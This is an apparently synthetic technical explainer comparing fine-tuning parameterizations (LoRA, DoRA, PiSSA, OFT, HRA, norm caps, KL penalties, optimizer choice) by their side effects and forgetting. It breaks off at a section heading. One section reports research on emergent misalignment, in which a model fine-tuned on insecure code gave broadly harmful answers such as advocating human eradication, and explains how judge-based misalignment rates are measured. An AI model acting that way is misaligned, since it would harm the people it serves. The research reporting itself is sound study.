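# How the Parameterization of a Fine-Tuning Update Shapes Its Unintended Side Effects

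## What counts as a side effect of fine-tuning, and how is it measured?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve one skill or change one habit, but it tends to change other things too. *PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 50,000 worked maths problems. The model's average score on three maths tests rose from 35.3% to 50.6%. Its score fell from 45.3% to 36.7% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows plain instructions about its answer, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. It also fell from 26.4% to 2.1% on Natural Questions, which consists of factual questions that people typed into Google.

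Maths was the *target behaviour* here, meaning what the trainers set out to change. A *side effect* is any change in behaviour outside the target, and *forgetting* is the side effect in which abilities the model already had get worse. Another laboratory also found a side effect of maths training. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on about 18,000 long worked solutions, then gave it 420 maths problems with instructions attached, such as "answer in Chinese" or "use exactly three bullet points". Average accuracy on their maths benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of the 420 prompts on which the model met every instruction fell from 15.95% (about 67 prompts) to 7.86% (33 prompts).

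### Why training on maths reaches everything else

A language model is a large collection of numbers called *weights*. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion of them, most of which sit in tables called weight matrices. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, and each layer multiplies such a list, x, by a weight matrix, W, and passes the result on. The model finally outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps.

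Write W₀ for a matrix before fine-tuning and W* for the same matrix afterwards. The *update* is the difference, ΔW = W* − W₀. For any input x, the layer now computes

W*x = W₀x + ΔWx.

The extra term ΔWx is the whole effect of fine-tuning on that layer, and the formula doesn't limit it to maths questions. A question about soup passes through the same matrix, so the layer's output for that question also changes by ΔWx, unless ΔW maps that question's x to zero.

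This is why *parameterization*, the formula that determines which updates training can reach and through which trainable numbers, is of interest. Full fine-tuning can reach any ΔW. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can reach only updates built from a few directions, and orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) rotates the matrix instead of adding to it. A restriction would help if it kept ΔWx small for inputs about soup while leaving it large enough for inputs about maths. This isn't guaranteed, because a restricted update can still alter something the model needs.

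The source of the training answers also matters. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the trainer supplies the answers, and the loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token in them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a question, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the others less likely. RL of this kind is *on-policy training* because it uses outputs the model has just produced. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point out in *RL's Razor* that such training can only reweight answers the model already gave some probability, whereas SFT can pull the model towards answers it would hardly ever have written.

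Huang and colleagues also ran RL on maths, again with all weights trainable. Maths accuracy reached 47.6%, the Natural Questions score barely changed, at 25.8%, and the IFEval score rose to 50.0%, which shows that a side effect can be a gain. In Fu and colleagues' work, RL from the same starting model reduced the share of prompts with every instruction met to 10.5%. Both results can be right, because Fu and colleagues attached their instructions to maths problems and IFEval does not, but they suggest that instruction following is evidently more than a single ability.

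### Four measures and their weak points

Researchers usually measure lost abilities by the drop in score on a benchmark unrelated to the fine-tuning target. The size of the drop depends heavily on which benchmark they choose. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.2 3B on maths lowered scores by between 3.8 and 20.2 points across three measures covering commonsense, general knowledge and programming.

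A drop in score can also reflect both lost knowledge and a changed style of answering. After full fine-tuning on maths by SFT, Huang and colleagues' smaller model, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, scored 12.7% on WinoGrande, where each question has two options and random guessing would score about 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that most answers were no longer in a form the scorer could parse, and the same problem may have contributed to the near-total collapse on Natural Questions. Such a change in format is still a side effect, and an annoying one for users, but it is different from a loss of knowledge.

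Loss on general text avoids the formatting problem because the model does not have to answer anything. Before and after fine-tuning, the experimenter runs the model on ordinary prose and records the average negative log-probability it assigns to each actual next token. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses web pages for this in its smaller experiments, and *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) uses Wikipedia text. The measure is sensitive but gives little information about what the model lost. A rise of 0.02 means that the geometric mean probability of the right token fell by about 2%, which could reflect slightly worse predictions everywhere or serious damage to one rare skill.

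Model editing, which changes a single stored fact, needs a narrower test. Suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. If the model then also places the Louvre in Rome, the edit has disturbed a neighbouring fact. A *locality score* is the share of neighbouring or unrelated prompts on which the model's answer stays the same. The model should now also say that the tower is in Italy, and that change counts as part of the target.

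The hardest side effect to measure is a new broad tendency. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers that advocated human eradication. This is called *emergent misalignment*, which means broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. The harm must lie outside the training domain, so a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify by giving more of it. The harm must also not be mere incompetence.

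Most studies report a judged misalignment rate. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. The fine-tuned model answers 72 open-ended questions.
2. A second model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, or labels it as a refusal or as stray code.
3. In a separate call, the judge scores the same answer from 0 to 100 for coherence.
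4. The experimenter discards refusals, code and anything with coherence below 50, then counts the share of the remaining answers with alignment below 30.

The coherence filter excludes gibberish because it can also score low on alignment, as *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains.

These rates are rough. With 72 answers, each answer shifts the rate by 1.4 percentage points. Studies also differ in whether they include incoherent answers in the denominator. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers for the same fine-tuned model. This difference matters when comparing parameterizations because a method that damages the model more will also produce more incoherent answers. If half of 100 answers are incoherent and ten are coherent and harmful,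 the rate is 10% among all answers but 20% among coherent ones.

Domingues and colleagues try to fix this with a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They score each model before and after fine-tuning, excluding items from the training domain, and also track general capability. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they train a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour misbehaved in quite different ways, so a single percentage can make two methods look equivalent when they are not.

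### KL divergence

All four measures need somebody to decide in advance what to look for. *KL divergence* is more general: it measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another. For distributions P and Q over possible answers a,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

Suppose the original model answers yes to a yes-or-no question half the time, and the fine-tuned model answers yes 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 with the original model first, and 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 with the fine-tuned model first.

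The order matters because the divergence weights each answer by its probability under the first distribution. If the fine-tuned model says yes 99% of the time, the divergence is 1.61 with the original model first and 0.64 with the fine-tuned model first. At 100%, the first value is infinite, because the fine-tuned model gives no probability to an answer that the original gave half the time, while the second is 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues put the original model first when they use the divergence to predict forgetting. The KL penalty common in RL, a training term that penalizes the model for moving its outputs away from those of a reference model, normally puts the model in training first. KL values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

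KL divergence also does not separate wanted change from unwanted change. If a model has got better at maths, its output distribution on maths prompts should have changed. The choice of prompts therefore matters as much as the order of the two distributions in the divergence.

### Why target success has to match

A model that fine-tuning has barely changed will show almost no side effects. This is also true, though less obvious, when a fine-tuning method has taught the model only part of what it should have.

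Comparing the side effects of two fine-tuning methods can mislead when one has learned more than the other. In a hypothetical example, the original model scores 30% on maths and 60% on a general test. Fine-tuning with method A gives 50% on maths and 48% on the general test, while method B gives 40% and 55%. B loses five points on the general test and A loses twelve, but B also gains only half as much on maths. Running A again at a lower learning rate gives 40% on maths and 58% on the general test, which beats B at the same maths score. Training B harder brings it to 50% on maths, but its general score drops to 41%, compared with A's 48%. A therefore does less damage than B at both maths scores, although it appeared to do more in the first comparison.

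With maths score on the horizontal axis and general score on the vertical axis, the line joining method A's two runs lies above the line joining method B's two runs throughout. Each line is a very sparse *learning–forgetting frontier*, which shows the best retention a method reaches at each level of target success, across its settings. A fair comparison is between frontiers, or between single runs with matched target success. Two methods can't be compared at a level of target success that one of them never reaches.

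Measuring a real frontier takes many more runs than the invented case. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models for theirs. Liu and colleagues swept the learning rate for each method and also saved models partway through training, and their results resemble the invented case. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as earlier work had found. But across the whole sweep, lowering the learning rate made full fine-tuning learn less and forget less too, and for any LoRA model they could find a fully fine-tuned one that was at least as good at the task and had forgotten less.

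Matching is also harder in practice because it depends on which test defines success. Li and colleagues used DoRA and MiLoRA, two variants of LoRA, to train Llama-3.1-8B to write code. MiLoRA had the larger side effect, raising loss on Wikipedia text by 0.0226, compared with 0.0135 for DoRA. Both averaged 37.8% on one coding test, but DoRA was two points ahead on a second, so it is not clear that the two had learned the same amount.

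### The question and the evidence

The question is whether the parameterization of an update affects its side effects *when target success is equal*, and whether a penalty on how far the outputs move has a larger effect. Four bodies of research bear on this. Capability fine-tuning, as in the maths cases, supplies most of the numbers on forgetting. Model editing and the closely related field of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge, have the narrowest targets, so effects on material close to the target are easiest to see there. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model learned from people's preferences, routinely uses KL penalties. In the fourth, researchers fine-tune models on narrow harmful data or on safety data and look for changes in character, refusals and reasoning.

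Few of the comparisons come from experiments designed to answer this question. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that each introduced a fine-tuning method and compared it with others. In 25 of them, at least one main comparison demonstrably used comparable data, adapted parts of the model and other applicable conditions. Nine documented repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline. Only seven documented choosing each method's learning rate separately, on validation data, from at least three candidates.

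## What does each form of update allow training to change?

Researchers often match fine-tuning methods by how many parameters each one trains. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains all 16,777,216 entries, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 parameters, and OFT with blocks of 32 trains 63,488. LoRA and OFT train similar numbers of parameters here, but they can produce almost none of the same updates.

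### Singular values, rank and size

Every weight matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The v's are input directions and the u's are output directions. Each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others in its set. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix. The σ's are the *singular values*, listed from largest to smallest. An input along v₁ comes out along u₁, σ₁ times as long. Any other input is a mixture of the v's, and the layer scales each part by its own σ, sends it along the matching u, and adds up the results.

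An update ΔW also has singular values, which determine its rank and its size. Its *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of independent directions the update acts on. Its size can be measured by the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, or by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. Because rank does not determine size, a rank-one update whose one nonzero singular value is huge can wreck a layer that a tiny full-rank update would leave almost unchanged.

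Full fine-tuning restricts neither rank nor size, and the only limits come from the learning rate and the number of steps.

### LoRA and its variants

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W₀ and train two thin matrices beside it:

W* = W₀ + sBA, with s = α/r.

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, B is m by r and A is r by n, so the method trains r(m + n) numbers. The trainer chooses the constant α. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Hu and colleagues developed the method because they hypothesized that the weight changes needed for a new task have a low "intrinsic rank". On GPT-3, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough in matrices whose full rank is 12,288.

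With r = 8, the update reduces an input x to the eight numbers in Ax and computes its whole effect on the output from them. It therefore has no effect on inputs with Ax = 0, which form a 4088-dimensional subspace of the 4096-dimensional input space. Training on maths can still affect how the model handles a question about soup, because a real input will almost never have Ax exactly zero. Training also picks A using the maths examples alone, so nothing pushes Ax towards zero for the soup question.

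LoRA limits the rank of an update but not its size. Multiplying B by ten makes the update ten times as large at the same rank. The limit on rank loosens as r grows, and Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA on all weight matrices approaches full fine-tuning as r nears their full rank. LoRA experiments also differ in which matrices they change. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, while many later experiments adapt every linear layer.

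Weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, from *DoRA* (2024), separates the length of each row of the matrix from its direction. In the notation of Li and colleagues,

W* = diag(m) N(W₀ + sBA),

where N scales every row to length 1 and the vector m holds a trained length for each row. By the count in *ChainDoRA* (2026), the direction part needs the same r(m + n) numbers as LoRA (m here being the number of rows), and the lengths come on top. For the 4096 by 4096 layer the total is 69,632.

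Those 4096 extra numbers let DoRA reach updates that LoRA can't. Suppose the best change to a layer were to make all its outputs 1% larger, so that ΔW = 0.01W₀. This update has full rank, so LoRA at rank 8 can't reach it, but DoRA can by lengthening every row by 1%. Despite its name, then, a DoRA update is not low-rank in general.

PiSSA and MiLoRA keep LoRA's two factors and change where they start. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, split W₀ into its r largest singular components and a remainder. They load the large components into the trainable factors and freeze the remainder:

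W* = W_res + sBA, with W_res = W₀ − sB₀A₀.

MiLoRA does the same with the r smallest components. The model again starts unchanged and has as many trainable values as with LoRA. The update is now the difference between the final and initial products, s(BA − B₀A₀). Meng and colleagues show that this equals a LoRA update of rank up to 2r, or 16 in the example.

The starting point affects the early course of training but doesn't limit where training can end. With LoRA, B is zero at first, so the gradient for A is zero and the gradient for B tends to be small. When Meng and colleagues trained LLaMA 2-7B on maths, the model scored 53.1% with PiSSA on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, against 42.3% with LoRA and 49.1% with full fine-tuning. MiLoRA's designers hoped that starting among the weakest components of W₀ would spare the model's existing knowledge, but its factors can move into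 the strongest components as soon as training begins.

However, all three runs used a learning rate of 0.00002. In *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025) later trained the same model on maths at rates from 0.00005 to 0.001. LoRA did badly at the low end of that range and improved as the rate rose, until training became unstable. Some of PiSSA's lead may therefore come from a learning rate that was too low for LoRA.

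### Rotations and reflections

Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies the old matrix instead of adding to it:

W* = W₀R, with RᵀR = I.

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every input as it is. The condition on R means that R changes no lengths and no angles, so it can only rotate or reflect. The layer rotates its input first and then treats it exactly as before. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*, introduced the method for image generators. (They write RW₀ because they store each neuron's weights as a column, but the operation is the same.)

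Substituting the sum of simple pieces into the formula changes each piece σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ into σᵢuᵢ(Rᵀvᵢ)ᵀ, so the singular values and output directions stay the same and only the input directions turn. The rows of the matrix also keep their lengths and the angles between them. Qiu and colleagues cared most about these angles. In a small experiment, they trained a network to reproduce pictures of flowers, then ran it using only the angle between each neuron's weights and its input, or only the magnitudes. The network reproduced the pictures almost perfectly from the angles alone but produced nothing useful from the magnitudes alone.

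Training needs a formula that always yields a rotation. OFT uses the Cayley transform,

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹,

where Q is skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. Any such Q gives a rotation, and Q = 0 gives the identity, which is where training starts. A full 4096 by 4096 rotation would need about 8.4 million numbers. Qiu and colleagues therefore cut R into small blocks along the diagonal, and *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (2025) keeps this layout in the faster version called OFTv2. A block of size b needs b(b − 1)/2 numbers, or 496 for b = 32, and 128 blocks make 63,488. The price is that each block can mix only its own 32 input coordinates.

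The resulting ΔW = W₀(R − I) is usually not low-rank. If every block rotates its inputs even slightly, R − I has rank 4096, and so does ΔW when W₀ has full rank. In the simple case where the rotation is by the same small angle throughout and all the singular values of W₀ are equal, the best rank-8 approximation of ΔW captures 8/4096 of its squared Frobenius norm, about 0.2%. A rank-one LoRA update can double the largest singular value of W₀, which no rotation can do, but neither method can scale all of W₀ by 1.01.

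A rotation can preserve the singular values of W₀ and still change the layer's behaviour. As Q grows, R can come arbitrarily close to −I, which would turn W₀ into −W₀. That would leave every singular value and every angle between rows unchanged but flip the sign of every output of the layer. Under rotation, the spectral norm of ΔW is at most twice the largest singular value of W₀, which is a very loose bound. Qiu and colleagues also tried a constrained version, COFT, that keeps R within a chosen distance of the identity.

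The guarantee may also be less distinctive than it looks, because a small unconstrained update mostly rotates the singular directions anyway. Li and colleagues calculated how far the singular values move under a small update in a random direction. To first order, σᵢ changes by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, so only n of the n² independent directions in a square matrix affect the singular values. Their typical movement is then 1/√n of the size of the update, which for n = 4096 is 1/64, or 1.6%. In trained Llama-3.1-8B models, the figure was 3–4% for LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA and about 11% for MiLoRA. Whether the exact guarantee improves retention is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues report different rankings.

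Much of the OFT software in use produces only approximate rotations. OFTv2 replaces the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform with the first few terms of an infinite series, so the result isn't exactly orthogonal. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the defect, the spectral norm of RᵀR − I, in 5184 trained blocks at the default setting and found values from 0.00000013 to 0.014. The worst block could lengthen an input by at most 0.7%, but the setting doesn't guarantee that the error stays this small. In this implementation, the defect was smaller at order 3 than at the default order 5, so using more terms doesn't always help.

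Zhao and colleagues propose the alternative W(I + S), where S is skew-symmetric. The defect of I + S is exactly the square of S's spectral norm. When that norm reaches 0.10, the program replaces I + S with the nearest rotation, folds it into the weights and resets S to zero. This keeps the defect at or below 0.01 on every pass through the layer.

Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, build R from mirrors instead. A Householder reflection, I − 2uuᵀ, reverses the part of the input along a unit vector u and leaves everything perpendicular to u alone. HRA multiplies r of these together:

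R = (I − 2u₁u₁ᵀ)(I − 2u₂u₂ᵀ) … (I − 2uᵣuᵣᵀ).

HRA trains rn numbers, so sixteen reflections on the example layer require 65,536, the same as LoRA at rank 8. An input perpendicular to all sixteen vectors doesn't change, so ΔW has rank at most 16. HRA is therefore both orthogonal and low-rank, whereas OFT with blocks is orthogonal but usually full-rank. A single reflection always reverses u completely, but two reflections with nearly the same u almost cancel and leave a small rotation.

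Yuan and colleagues warn that some OFT code stores a full 32 by 32 table for each block and derives Q from it. This raises the count of trainable numbers to 131,072 without making any more rotations reachable. OFT and LoRA counts also diverge in layers that aren't square, because OFT's count depends only on the input width, while LoRA's depends on both the input and output widths. When Huang and colleagues compared methods on the whole of Qwen2.5-7B, their group with roughly 20 million trainable numbers included OFT at 17.55 million, LoRA at 20.19 million and DoRA at 21.58 million.

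### Caps on size

A norm-bounded update has a limit on its size, and the choice of norm strongly affects how much the update can change the layer's output. Suppose no entry of ΔW may exceed 0.001 in absolute value in the 4096 by 4096 layer. If every entry is +0.001, the update has rank one and a spectral norm of 4.1. If the entries are +0.001 or −0.001 at random, the spectral norm is about 0.13. Both updates reach the entrywise limit and have a Frobenius norm of 4.1, but the first can move an output 32 times as far as the second.

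A spectral cap rules out the first case directly. If the largest singular value of ΔW is at most 0.1, the update can change the output for any input by at most 0.1 times the input's length. The cap does not limit how many directions can change by that much. The Frobenius norm could still reach 6.4 at full rank but only 0.28 at rank 8, so adding a rank limit makes the constraint much tighter.

Wang and colleagues built such a combination, NB-LoRA. They write the update as

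ΔW = 2BᵀSA, with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where A and B are both r rows deep and S is a diagonal matrix of ceilings. The side condition stops A and B from both being large, and a variant of the Cayley transform enforces it automatically. The method trains as many numbers as LoRA, plus up to r more if it also learns how to divide the total allowance among the ceilings. Wang and colleagues prove that every update with rank at most r and singular values under the ceilings is reachable, so the parameterization adds no hidden restriction.

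An earlier method, DeLoRA, lacks this property. It controls the Frobenius norm of the update by normalizing its factors and multiplying by a scale γ. When γ is frozen, the norm is bounded, but DeLoRA can produce only some of the updates within the bound, and it starts training at the edge of the permitted region. If training can change γ, the norm is no longer bounded.

The ceiling can also depend on the layer. In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) write ΔW as UΣVᵀ and clip the trained values in Σ at a chosen quantile of W₀'s singular values, so a layer whose W₀ has small singular values gets a low ceiling. The clipped values are the singular values of ΔW only if the columns of U and V are perpendicular and of length 1. Their method, SCLoRA, encourages this with a penalty but does not guarantee it.

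Wang and colleagues argue for capping the size of the update, ΔW, because the trainer often has no access to the data behind the model's existing abilities. To a first approximation, the update changes the loss on an old example by g·ΔWx, where x is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. When x and g are unknown, limiting the size of ΔW still limits the worst-case change. But the cap doesn't restrict the update's direction, and a small update in a bad direction may do more harm than a large one in a harmless direction.

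### Keeping an update out of chosen directions

Projected updates restrict the direction and leave the size free. Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, protect the k strongest singular components of W₀. With those k output directions as the columns of Uₖ and the input directions as the columns of Vₖ, their update is

ΔW = P_L B A P_R, where P_L = I − UₖUₖᵀ and P_R = I − VₖVₖᵀ.

P_R removes the part of the input along the protected input directions before the update acts on it, so an input along v₁ still comes out as σ₁u₁. P_L removes anything the update would add along the protected output directions. With P_L alone, the layer's response to v₁ would keep its old part along u₁ but could gain a new part in another direction.

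The trainable parameters are the same as LoRA's. Xiong and Xie used k = 16 and k = 128. In the example layer, k = 128 protects 128 input directions and leaves 3968 open. Because the size of BA is unlimited, the update could create a new singular component stronger than any of the protected ones. Protecting the strongest singular directions also assumes that they matter most. W₀ stretches inputs most along those directions, but a question about soup may depend heavily on weaker ones.

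Other methods choose the directions from data. LoRA-Null builds its starting adapter around directions that representative inputs hardly use, although this choice, like MiLoRA's, only sets where training starts. Orthogonal gradient descent stores the gradient directions that mattered for earlier tasks and removes them from every new gradient. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes the squared movement of each weight rather than blocking any direction, with a larger penalty for weights to which the old task is more sensitive. The last two methods need some data from the old task to identify what to protect.

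### Limits on the outputs

A KL penalty leaves the weights alone and adds a term to the loss:

total loss = task loss + β · average over prompts x in D of KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

Here π(·|x) is the trained model's distribution over answers to x, π_ref is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds no trainable parameters and works with full fine-tuning, LoRA or OFT. A strong enough training signal from the task can outweigh the penalty, so it isn't a hard limit.

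The penalty's weakness is that it measures changes only on D. Learning Without Forgetting, an older output-matching method, records the original network's outputs on the new task's data and trains the network to stay near them, so if the new task is maths, the record covers only maths prompts. In a single layer, any ΔW that gives zero for all the inputs arising from D incurs no penalty, however large it is. A few thousand tokens of varied text could span all 4096 input directions, leaving no nonzero ΔW with zero penalty, but inputs that are rare in D would still have very little weight in the average. Any protection for other prompts comes from generalization, which the penalty doesn't guarantee.

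A trust region limits how far the outputs can move from those of the current model in one training step. Many steps in the same direction can still take the model far from where it began, unless a penalty discourages moving away from the original model.

### The optimizer sets a limit too

The optimizer is the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights, and it restricts each step even in full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues use a framework in which the next weights are the best choice inside a small ball around the current ones:

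Wₜ₊₁ = the W that minimizes ⟨Gₜ, W − Wₜ⟩ subject to ‖W − Wₜ‖ ≤ ρ.

Gₜ is the gradient, and the angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives the predicted change in loss. The radius ρ acts as the learning rate, and the norm determines the shape of the step.

Under the Frobenius norm, the best step points down the gradient. If the norm is the largest absolute entry, the best step moves every entry by ρ, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, behaves roughly like this, although it also averages gradients over time. Under the spectral norm, the best step keeps the gradient's singular directions and sets all its nonzero singular values to ρ. Muon, a newer optimizer, approximates this step.

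The norm that limits an optimizer's steps also affects the finished model. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, with each optimizer and measured the stable rank of the weights, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. It averaged 66 with AdamW, a common form of Adam, and 115 with Muon, whose steps are equally large in all directions. The inputs to the layers were also sparser under AdamW, with more of their size in a few coordinates. An entrywise limit suits sparse inputs. If each weight can change by at most ρ, an output coordinate can move by at most ρ times the sum of the input's absolute values. For an input of length 1, that sum is 1 if a single coordinate is active and 64 if all 4096 are equally active. Liu and colleagues use this to help explain their finding that a model forgets less when fine-tuning uses the same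 optimizer as pretraining.

In full fine-tuning, the learning rate and the number of steps limit how far each weight can move. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a thousand steps that use only the sign of the gradient can't move any entry by more than 0.01. In LoRA, the same limit applies to the entries of A and B, and its effect on ΔW depends on the scale s and the current size of A and B. Hu and colleagues note that under Adam, tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. In OFT, the learning rate controls angles of rotation.

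This suggests that PiSSA may start fast because both of its factors begin well away from zero, so an equal step in A and B produces a larger ΔW than in LoRA. Meng and colleagues instead attribute LoRA's slowness to small gradients, but they trained with AdamW, whose step size hardly depends on the scale of the gradient. The same learning rate limits the update differently in each method, so a comparison that doesn't tune it separately for each is hard to interpret.

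| Constraint | What it bounds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Nothing beyond the optimizer's own limits | Rank, size and direction |
| LoRA | Rank, at most r | Size, and the choice of directions |
| DoRA | Rank of the change made before the rows are rescaled | Row lengths, total rank and size |
| PiSSA, MiLoRA | Rank, at most 2r | Size, and all directions once training starts |
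| OFT with blocks | Singular values, row lengths and angles between rows (approximately in OFTv2); mixing only within blocks | Angle of rotation, and rank up to full |
| HRA | The same singular values, lengths and angles, plus rank at most r | Which input directions change |
| Entrywise cap | Largest change to any one weight | Rank, and how far the changes add up along one direction |
| Frobenius cap | Total squared change | Rank, and whether the change is concentrated or spread out |
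| Spectral cap | Largest change in output per unit of input | Rank, and how many directions reach the cap |
| OPLoRA | Rank, and any change to the top k singular components | Size, and every direction outside the top k |
| KL penalty | Puts a price on output changes, averaged over chosen prompts | Weights, and outputs on all other prompts |
| Trust region | Output change in one step, on the prompts used | The total change over many steps |
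| Optimizer | Size of one step, entrywise for Adam and spectral for Muon (both roughly) | Direction within the ball, and the total over many steps |

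## Does LoRA disturb a model less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA has a reputation for preserving a model's other abilities, and much of that reputation comes from one set of experiments. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on programming and on maths. Some runs continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or mathematical web pages. Others used questions with answers, either 73 million tokens about programming from the Magicoder dataset or 103 million tokens of maths from MetaMathQA. The experiments compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to every linear layer.

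They measured programming with HumanEval, which has 164 short Python problems, and maths with GSM8K. They measured retention by averaging scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of commonsense and school science. They read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to each option, so a change in answering style alone could not be mistaken for a collapse in retention.

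After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of the HumanEval problems and LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%. Retention was 54.5% for full fine-tuning and 61.7% for LoRA. LoRA had learned less and forgotten less, which could simply mean that it had changed the model less. Biderman and colleagues recognised this and also compared forgetting at similar levels of learning. Their results at different training lengths include these pairs, where an epoch is one pass through the data:

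| Training data | LoRA: target score | LoRA: retention | Full fine-tuning: target score | Full fine-tuning: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | 22.4% (rank 256, 20 billion tokens) | 61.7% | 21.8% (4 billion tokens) | 59.9% |
| Programming questions | 49.8% (rank 256, 4 epochs) | 63.1% | 49.7% (8 epochs) | 44.6% |
| Mathematical web pages | 20.3% (rank 256, 16 billion tokens) | 62.0% | 22.4% (4 billion tokens) | 62.9% |
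| Maths questions | 62.4% (rank 64, 4 epochs) | 60.8% | 64.1% (2 epochs) | 59.9% |

On the programming questions, LoRA retained 18.5 points more than full fine-tuning at the same HumanEval score. On raw code it retained only 1.8 points more, and needed five times as much data to do so. Full fine-tuning did better on both measures with the mathematical web pages, and on maths questions each method did better on one measure. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for maths. This conclusion is much narrower than their paper's title.

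Overlong training doesn't explain LoRA's lead on programming questions. After one epoch, full fine-tuning had already fallen to 59.5% retention, below LoRA's 63.1% after four. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning forgot no less when they added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, or dropout in the attention layers, which randomly ignores some links between tokens.

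The learning rate is a more plausible explanation. In a two-epoch sweep, full fine-tuning scored best on HumanEval at a rate of 0.00005 and on GSM8K at 0.00001. The best rate was therefore five times higher for programming questions, where full fine-tuning forgot the most, than for maths questions.

### What a learning-rate sweep changes

For each method, Biderman and colleagues chose the learning rate with the best target score and measured forgetting only at that rate. Liu and colleagues, whose sweep found a better tradeoff between target score and forgetting with full fine-tuning, argue that this selection method explains why their results differ.

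A trainer who picks the learning rate with the highest maths score ends up at the far end of each frontier, where the last gains in maths may come with a large loss of retention. The comparison then leaves out the milder fully fine-tuned models, which are the ones that compete with LoRA.

In their smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues trained a 123-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on MetaMathQA for about two epochs and evaluated it every 300 steps. They tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, and five for LoRA at each of four ranks from 4 to 128. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning even though they tried more settings for it.

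The experiment on Llama-2-7B largely followed the 2024 recipe for maths questions. Liu and colleagues trained for one epoch, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for full fine-tuning and from 0.00005 to 0.0005 for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the optimizer also used in the model's pretraining, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Choosing each method's learning rate by maths score alone reproduced the 2024 pattern, but at smaller rates full fine-tuning tended to learn more than LoRA and forget less.

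This is good evidence about maths, but not about programming, where LoRA did best. Biderman and colleagues already thought full fine-tuning slightly preferable on MetaMathQA. Liu and colleagues ran their 7B comparison only on that dataset, and the LoRA learning rates they list for GPT-2 are also for maths. LoRA's 18.5-point lead on programming questions may also shrink under a sweep, but they didn't test this.

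### What the learning rate does on its own

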